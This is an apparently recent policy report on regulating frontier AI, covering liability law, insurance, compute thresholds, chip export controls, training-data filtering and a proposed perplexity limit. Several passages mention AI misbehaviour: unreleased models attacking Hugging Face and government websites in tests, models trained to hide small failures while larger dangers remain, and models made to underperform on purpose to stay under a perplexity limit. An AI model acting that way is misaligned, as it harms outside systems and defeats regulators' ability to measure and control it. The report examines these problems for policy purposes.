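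Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes a more political argument. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so a regulator that insisted on safety would let the public use only a restricted version, while a few companies kept the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and whoever controlled the licensing board would control them. This is a serious objection because it starts from the same premise as the case for licensing, that AI could become very powerful, and this makes it matter more who is allowed to have it.

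John deVadoss's essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published by IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, adds the objection that the US Constitution may protect model weights (the trained parameters) as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, and would include safeguards for free expression in any licensing system either way. A licensing law would therefore need careful drafting, but the objection is perhaps not a reason to abandon it.

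Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar position with a different argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so a defence that depends on keeping models away from people would eventually fail. They therefore want society to become better at withstanding misuse. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

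For example, Howard suggests that if a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, governments could secure the printers, which would be a big job but a smaller one than policing every computer. This would still be control in advance, but it would apply to the equipment an attacker needs next rather than to the model.

Some of these writers have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and *How should AI be regulated?* notes that Ng has a stake in several AI start-ups. It adds that Arvind Narayanan, an academic who is usually sceptical of the industry, also found SB 1047 too restrictive. Howard points out that many of the people who wrote a leading proposal for regulating frontier models had connections to OpenAI and Google, which might benefit if new rivals needed permission. Since both sides have possible conflicts of interest, their arguments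 have to be judged on their merits.

### Who pays if the user can't

The hammer and motor analogies support both punishing people who misuse a model and making its developer pay when it causes harm. Ng and Howard want the first policy and mostly oppose the second. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), says that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them.

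That leaves a gap when the user has no money, cannot be found or does not fear a lawsuit, because a developer with no liability has less reason to make an attack harder. Ng's analogy also treats the component as a minor contribution to the harm, like the motor in a guided bomb, which is easy to supply. A model could contribute much more to a biological weapon if it supplied expert knowledge that the attacker lacked. Governments already require export licences for accurate machine tools, most of which make harmless parts, because a few buyers want them for centrifuges.

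The comparison works much better for fake reviews and ordinary fraud, where the model saves the offender some effort and investigators can often find the offender.

### Are models like people?

In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to rules based on what a model can do. He argues that everyone is capable of crime, yet the state does not lock everyone up as a precaution. It punishes crimes, makes people pay for the harm they cause and supervises risky activities. He would treat AI the same way. A test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting in which a model might work, including tools that did not exist at the time of the test.

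Despite the headline, Stoica wants to act before harm occurs. He accepts testing and certification as a baseline, and proposes an "AI Safety Management System" with continuous, independent assessment of how models behave in use. He would also protect companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly, much as aviation regulators protect companies that report their own violations. Stoica is executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models by how users judge their answers, and of two other technology companies. He therefore has a commercial interest in both evaluation and light rules for developers.

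He is right about testing. A laboratory test missed Volkswagen's cheating software, and a conversation with a model can vary in far more ways than a drive on a test track. The comparison with prison is weaker, for several reasons.

All copies of a model share its faults, so a flaw that appears in one conversation can appear in thousands of others on the same day. By contrast, if one accountant is dishonest, other accountants are no more likely to steal. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded.

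Comparing a test to prison is also wrong, because delaying a release takes away nobody's liberty. The developer loses revenue, and its customers have to wait to use the model. Those losses can be large, but governments routinely impose similar ones on drug companies.

Society does check some people in advance. Pilots and doctors need licences before they work, however well they have behaved. Stoica himself mentions driving, medicine and critical infrastructure as activities that combine baseline qualifications with responsibility for results. *AI’s Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) would extend the idea to AI by requiring engineers to hold a licence before they make commercial AI products.

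Stoica could reasonably reply that the example of the doctor supports a rule on use, because a medical licence controls who may practise medicine, while anyone may read the textbooks. Under such a rule, a hospital might need approval to let a model prescribe drugs, but the developer would not need approval to train it. This seems the right approach for hospitals, banks and power stations, which are easy to find and have something to lose. It does less to stop someone from misusing a model at home, because that person will not apply for a licence.

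*Responsibility follows control* (2026) suggests a compromise based on drink-driving law. States limit how much a driver may drink, license bars and, in many cases, let victims sue a bar that served someone visibly drunk. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. Under the post's proposal, a government could block a model's release only when rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

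### What the law provides now

People are already suing AI developers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists 12 American cases, most of them about chatbots and their users' mental health. Plaintiffs filed seven complaints against OpenAI in California on November 6, 2025. Another complaint, filed that December, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

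*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide, has gone further towards testing the law than any other case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases. The settlements are a change, since Sharma wrote in 2025 that plaintiffs had seen little success against technology companies. But a settlement sets no precedent, and it leaves other developers unsure what a court would have required.

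| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Applies to AI developers as to everyone else | The victim must show that the developer took too little care |
| US product liability | Courts disagree on whether software is a product | If it is, some claims don't require proof of carelessness |
| California's AB 316 | In force | A defendant cannot escape by arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
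| California's SB 243 | In force | People harmed by certain violations can sue the operators of companion chatbots |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | The maker of defective software, including AI, pays without proof of carelessness |
| EU AI Liability Directive | The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 | It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault |

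The new EU Product Liability Directive is a substantial change. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect where a claim is probably sound but very hard to prove for technical reasons. The directive sets no general limit on the total a company might pay.

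The Directive has gaps that matter for frontier AI. Businesses cannot claim compensation under it, and neither can people whose only loss is money. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An open-weight model from a university would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a model would qualify if a company published it to attract customers for its other services.

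American negligence law has a different gap, because it generally compensates physical injury but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim. A human agent would have committed fraud, but a model is not a legal person. He suggests that courts require developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the worst behaviour itself, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, so the victim would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong.

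That last proposal would help because experts are scarce. Many people who understand frontier models work or have worked for their developers, and independent evaluators depend on developers for access to the models.

### Everyday harms

Liability has a reasonable chance of working for harms like those in the chatbot cases. The conversation usually leaves a written record, the injured person or their family has a reason to sue, and the companies can pay. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books and is still in business. These harms also happen often enough for a company to learn from the first cases and change its product before many more occur.

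Regulators would have trouble improving on liability by writing rules in advance. They could require a developer to test how a model responds to a suicidal teenager, and probably should, but they could not write a rule for every conversation that might go wrong. A developer that expects to pay damages when a conversation causes harm has a reason to keep looking for such failures.

Rules on use can also be expensive to enforce, because they apply to so many people. Dean Ball's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024) distinguishes rules on use from rules on conduct. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, with some exceptions for medicine and safety. A general-purpose model can guess a person's mood from a phone camera, so Ball asks whether the model is now illegal in every European office. A conduct rule would avoid this problem because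 it would treat software the same as people, who may lawfully guess each other's moods.

Samuel Hammond, whose argument Ball was answering, agreed that conduct rules were better than the EU's approach. But he replied that they still cover far more people than a rule that uses training compute to pick out a few laboratories. Hammond is clearly right about the number of parties to supervise, though supervising those laboratories would not prevent most fraud.

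Liability also burdens honest developers. Leicht complains in *AI Is Not A Product* that it gives a company no credit for the people its system has helped. A model that improves a million diagnoses and botches a hundred may be well worth having, but only the patients with botched diagnoses sue. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a court deciding what care was reasonable can take wider benefits into account.

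### Rare disasters

AI companies could not pay for the worst harm that people fear from AI. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $500 billion would cover about 38,000 deaths. OpenAI could pay for fewer than that, since a valuation is not cash and its shares would collapse after a disaster. In an essay in Noema, Gabriel Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so even the richest developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed.

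Ramakrishnan points out that liability can even encourage recklessness after a disaster. A company that expects a lawsuit to ruin it has little more to lose, so it might gamble on a more powerful model that could earn enough to save it.

Insurers have been nervous about much smaller losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, but they reflect a worry that also applies to developers. A fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims together, and insurance depends on most customers not claiming at the same time.

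Developers can still buy some insurance. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true amount was much lower. Even the higher figure is less than the $500 million of primary insurance for a site with one large reactor, and reactor owners can also draw on a shared pool.

Harm is also harder to trace in the cases that matter most. An attacker can run an open-weight model on a private computer, remove its safeguards and leave no record with the developer. If an epidemic followed, investigators might never learn that AI had played a part. With a closed model, the developer may have logs, but a court would still have to decide how much the model's advice contributed to someone else's deliberate crime.

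Some harm comes from the developers themselves. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments in the summer of 2026 in which unreleased models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. Howard had argued in 2023 that developing a model could not be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He could still argue that testing a model is a way of using it, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory and would no longer be an alternative to regulating development. Ordinary negligence law does cover these incidents, as Ramakrishnan notes, but product liability may not, since the developer had not sold anything.

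Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials or courts do, which is normally a reason to rely on liability. But nobody yet understands some of the worst dangers well, including loss of control over a model and the use of models to help make biological weapons. Liability gives developers a reason not to investigate these dangers, because an internal study that reveals one can become the plaintiff's best evidence. Ramakrishnan calls this perverse, since society depends on the same companies to discover the risks.

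Rare disasters therefore meet almost none of the conditions for relying on liability. The developer could not pay the damages, a court might be unable to trace the cause, and the threat of a lawsuit could discourage the research that would reduce the danger. Rules on use add little deterrence for someone who has already decided to commit mass murder. Resilience could still help a great deal, because better defences against epidemics work whichever model the attacker used, or if they used none.

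### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil has the most developed plan for extending liability to disasters. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the basic problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and courts rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as the law already does to blasting with dynamite, and use punitive damages in small cases to make developers pay for the disasters they risked.

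Suppose that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and that its developer could pay at most $500 billion. Other people would bear the remaining $9.5 trillion. Multiplying that amount by the probability of the disaster gives an expected loss of $950 million that the developer can ignore.

Suppose the same weakness also has a one in 100 chance of causing a smaller incident that does $100 million of damage. To make the developer bear the whole risk, a court hearing the smaller case would add $95 billion in punitive damages, because a one in 100 chance of paying $95 billion is an expected cost of $950 million. The developer could pay, and it would have a reason to spend money on safety before either event.

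If the smaller incident had only a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the court would have to add $950 billion, which the developer does not have. With these figures, the scheme can charge for the full risk only if the smaller incident is at least about 19 times as likely as the disaster. Weil concedes that his plan deters large incidents only when they are associated with more likely small ones, and he doubts that any politically realistic policy would do much about other large incidents.

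A second problem is that a developer could prevent the warning incidents without reducing the danger behind them. It might, for instance, train a model to avoid small, visible failures without fixing what could cause a large one. Weil agrees that this is a risk, and would concentrate punitive damages on incidents closely tied to the larger danger, so that a company could not easily prevent those incidents without also reducing that danger.

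Courts would find it difficult to calculate the damages, because the judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, using evidence that comes mostly from the defendant. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model faces the same uncertainty, but it can employ specialists and revise its view. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. The award in the example is 950 times the compensation, so the plan would probably need a change in the law.

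Even so, the idea is useful for some risks. Unreleased models that break into other companies' computers are the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, and under ordinary liability rules the developers owe only for the damage the models did.

### Insurance and disclosure

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. An announcement of a talk by him describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). The insurer could then act as an outside examiner, without a new government agency.

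Requiring developers to carry liability insurance works only if someone will sell it. Insurers that exclude chatbot errors from ordinary business cover seem unlikely to insure against an engineered epidemic at a price anyone would pay. Requiring only as much cover as insurers offer would leave most of the losses from a disaster uninsured, while requiring much more would amount to a ban, because developers couldn't buy it. Someone would also have to measure a model's dangerous capabilities before deciding how much insurance its developer needed, and that is much of the work of approving a model.

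*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers record a model's risks and intended capabilities before training, allow audits of its internal workings during development, and pause to assess it if unexpected abilities appear. These records would help a court decide whether the company had been careful, and help a careful company defend itself.

Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers in the United States already have a legal duty to take some precautions. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat's owner had been careless in not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not have one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally lax. In its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the government suggests having a plan to halt development of a model that poses an unacceptable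 risk. They think a company without such a plan is probably already in breach of its duty. No court has confirmed this, and a judge might give a voluntary document much less weight than they do.

They model enforcement on the Price-Anderson Act, capping liability for developers that a federal body has certified. The cap might persuade companies to open their records. But it would weaken the deterrent against the largest accidents, which is already too weak, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the certification.

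Ramakrishnan's remedies are meant to counter developers' incentive to avoid finding out about harm. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for harm, hid what it found, or did not employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, it could make directors personally liable if the company had not employed such evaluators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Personal liability for directors is the most promising remedy, since a company's bankruptcy would not protect them. But no director could pay for a catastrophe either, and a director who expects the company to succeed may give the risk little weight.

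Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such changes would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, he thought the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent parties the power to check. Like the baseline tests Stoica accepts, those duties would apply before anyone was hurt.

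## Controlling the chips and computing power behind frontier AI

A government can enforce a duty before anyone is hurt only if it knows which developers the duty covers. Aviation authorities can wait for manufacturers to apply for approval, because nobody can sell airliners in secret. But a developer can train an AI model privately and then put it on the internet in an afternoon. Many researchers therefore want governments to start with the chips, which are much harder to hide than software.

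### What chips have in common with nuclear equipment

Most later proposals build on an argument by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy published data or a published algorithm, but chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to control:

- They are easy to detect in bulk. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, without counting the cooling.
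- Whoever holds them can stop other people from using them.
- Officials can count them and measure how fast they work.
- Very few companies make them. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Frontier developers also need chips. The computing power behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, mainly because developers paid for more chips.

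AI chips are more like centrifuges than like the enriched uranium they are often compared to, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip used to train one model can be used again to train the next. The data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant, and the trained model to the enriched uranium.

Chips look easier to control than centrifuges. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking rely on only one. Kemp thinks that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge, whereas ASML's chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports will not pick them up.

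Aguirre (2025) notes in *How to not build AGI* that chips, unlike uranium, can be manufactured with built-in controls. A chip could be made to work only in an approved location, connect only to approved chips, or shut down unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. Aguirre wants governments to use such controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Phones already use similar hardware to block unapproved software. AI chips might need stronger protection, because they might have to withstand tampering by a government that owns them and can take them apart, while phones mostly have to withstand thieves.

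Leicht favours regulating inputs for a different reason. An autonomous AI agent can do things that neither its developer nor its user predicted, so he expects rules about its effects to be confusing and burdensome. Rules on finished products also miss models that a company uses only internally. However, his "inputs" include developers and access to their models, and he leaves open whether controls on access should rely on computing power. His argument therefore supports regulating early more than it supports regulating chips.

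### Estimating training compute

Governments can also use computing power to decide which models to regulate. For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.

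PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives one of the European Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations,

which is the Commission's figure. A much larger model, with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^25.

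A regulator can check the result against the number of chips and how long they ran. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours and performed 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 490 trillion a second per chip. At that speed, the cluster of 20,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. A developer that reported a tenth of its true figure would have to explain what it used its chips for during the rest of the time.

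### Where the law draws the line

As of July 27, 2026, the EU's AI Act still presumed that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The threshold is 10^26 in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate) and South Korea (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York law's starting date.

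| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Many duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test; exempts academic research at accredited universities | Starts January 1, 2027 |
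| South Korea AI Basic Act | More than 10^26 | Criteria also include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights | In force, with most fines deferred during 2026 |

The model with 200 billion parameters would exceed the European threshold but reach less than a fifth of the others. The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes as part of the test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

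None of these laws limits how much computing power a developer may use. Crossing a threshold instead brings duties such as assessing and reporting risks. Some researchers want actual limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. Aguirre's proposal would regulate training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27, while another would prohibit it above 10^24. The thousandfold difference between these two bans suggests little agreement about where the danger begins.

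A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which AI developers to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a threshold would leave the rest of the industry alone. Developers can also work out whether they are covered before they start training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts these advantages but advises against using compute alone. It concludes that a threshold may work best as an initial filter to find the companies that deserve a closer look.

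### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, and from letting it work for longer on each question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites both changes as reasons why the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, has become a weaker measure. California and New York include reinforcement learning when totalling a model's training compute. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold covers the computing power a model uses after training, so two models with the same legal status could differ greatly in what they can do.

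A developer can also build on somebody else's model through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. This transfers much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing power. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission counts the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. California's definition covers later changes to an existing model but doesn't mention distillation. A company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

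Better algorithms cause a slower but more serious problem by reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The plausible range is 5 to 14 months per halving, which would put the wait between 17 months and nearly four years.

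Legislators can raise the threshold as training runs grow, to keep covering only a few companies, or lower it as algorithms improve, to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability. California chose the first aim. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend changes so that the definition keeps applying to models at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might also become dangerous, but left them to possible later laws. The European Commission must amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which could justify raising or lowering it.

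One alternative is to define the frontier by test results instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* would include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would cover distilled models, but a developer could not be sure whether its model qualified until it had finished training.

A determined developer might also avoid large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how someone could spread a training run across many small clusters, each below the size that regulators monitor. Governments could monitor smaller clusters too, though this would intrude on many more ordinary users. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, which a skilled developer might be able to disguise.

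### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict an input to frontier AI, the advanced chips it runs on. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of these chips to China based on each chip's performance, much as the nuclear suppliers' list restricts machine tools based on their accuracy. The United States also restricts equipment for making the chips. It has revised the chip limits several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call this repeated circumvention, although selling a chip that met the rules was legal.

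Until recently, a Chinese company could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in a data centre abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators will presumably have to find out who their customers are, which is harder than checking a shipping address. In December, The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* reported that Congress was considering tighter limits in the annual defence bill.

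The evidence on whether the controls slow Chinese developers is mixed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations from the figures in the company's technical report, a third of the EU's threshold. The model still competed with the best American ones of the time. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

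Access to foreign data centres seems to matter too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to them. Moonshot might find substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China.

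The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies somewhat, since these companies would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if domestic chips were just as good. Nobody knows by how much, because we can't observe what the same companies would have done with unlimited chips. In the longer term, the controls could also become less effective by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

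### Where the comparison breaks down

Horowitz and Kahn's essay, published by AI Frontiers, is a critique of the whole comparison with nuclear weapons. They make three main objections.

AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. If a country without a suitable reactor orders highly enriched uranium, a licensing office can reasonably ask why. But an order for 10,000 AI chips might be for drug research, customer service or cyberattacks, and the buyer may later switch from one to another. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear power station can run without the processes that make bomb material, whereas a model that helps chemists find new drugs could use the same ability to help someone make a nerve agent. Because AI is so general, controls on chips delay many more honest buyers than controls on centrifuges do.

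The second objection, that AI has no input governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, is less convincing. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the main obstacle to a bomb is the industrial plant that enriches it. If Kemp is right about how easily states can build centrifuges, nuclear suppliers have less control than Horowitz and Kahn assume. The most advanced chips, by contrast, still depend on a single maker of lithography machines. Horowitz and Kahn are right that this concentration may not last, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

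The bigger difference is that a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, whereas a country that has enriched 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for about one bomb, must do the work again for a second. Sastry and colleagues note that running a copy may take only a few dozen chips, although training the model takes thousands. They see no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing a model's weights, which gives everyone the model without the need to train it.

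Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the strategic value of AI is continuous, so a slightly worse model is usually only slightly less useful. By contrast, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes how other countries treat it. This difference is a good reason to doubt that chip controls could decide a contest between great powers, but it applies less well to misuse. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce the harm.

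*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz acknowledges that the two technologies differ in many ways, but finds that researchers often use the comparison for purposes that do not need a close match, such as learning from failures. According to some of the works, for example, the Soviet Union rejected the postwar American plan for international nuclear control partly because it suspected the plan would lock in American dominance. China has an obvious reason to see chip controls the same way. "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz covers, tries to address this concern with a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict non-members' access to chips.

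### How much time a control can buy

If others will eventually catch up, the value of a control depends on how long that takes. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates the delay from scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity.

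These figures are weak evidence of whether chip controls work. Amazon faced no ban on buying chips, yet its open-weight model was further behind than Moonshot's. Some companies also choose to keep their best models closed.

The figures matter more for rules that apply only to the leading developers. If the United States required every closed American model to have safeguards against hacking, attackers could probably still download an open-weight model that matched a closed one about six or seven months after the closed one reached a new level of skill, and remove any safeguards it had. To stay effective for longer, the rule would have to cover open-weight developers, the strongest of which is in China.

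A half-year delay can still be useful. When Anthropic's model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, a delay of that length gave software companies time to fix many of them, although some customers take much longer to install updates. Half a year would be far too short to build vaccine factories or replace the control systems in power stations. Nuclear export controls may have delayed some governments for years. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that controls on computing power might affect when people get a capability more than whether they get it, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare.

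The lag could be shorter or longer in practice than the three-month average. An open-weight model might match the best closed models at a particular dangerous task even if it is behind overall. But developers often test their strongest models for some time before releasing them, so defenders who get early access have longer to prepare than the gap between public releases.

### Filtering dangerous training data

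Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so another option is to control what it learns. *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, suggests banning training on data that could teach a model to hack or to make biological weapons. This would regulate data as an input without limiting chips.

Moonshot tried a voluntary version with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

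The filter raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. Perhaps this is because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to learn. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so anyone with suitable data can try to teach the model what the company left out.

Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject while preserving their other abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore with up to 300 million tokens of further training. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a conversation, and a much larger model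 might infer more of what was removed.

A government could require training data to be filtered, but it would have trouble checking that this had been done. Inspectors can count chips without access to a data centre's software, but a training set contains trillions of words, and much of that text is a valuable trade secret. They would probably have to test the finished model to see whether the filter had worked.

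### Limiting capability by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

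Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives the next three words in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This is the same uncertainty, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit on perplexity would be a minimum.

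A perplexity threshold would capture algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses, because a developer that finds a better algorithm will usually get a lower perplexity from the same number of chips. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well before a large training run, because it tends to fall smoothly as they add computing power and data.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan works for a commercial rival, which gives him reasons to criticise the idea,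 but he also led some of the best-known research on how models' predictions improve with computing power.

The risk of gaming seems especially serious. To do well in a crash test, a carmaker has to make its car stronger, at least where the test hits it. But a developer close to a perplexity limit would want its model to do badly, and could make it slightly less confident in its predictions. An outside examiner would need access to the model itself to notice this.

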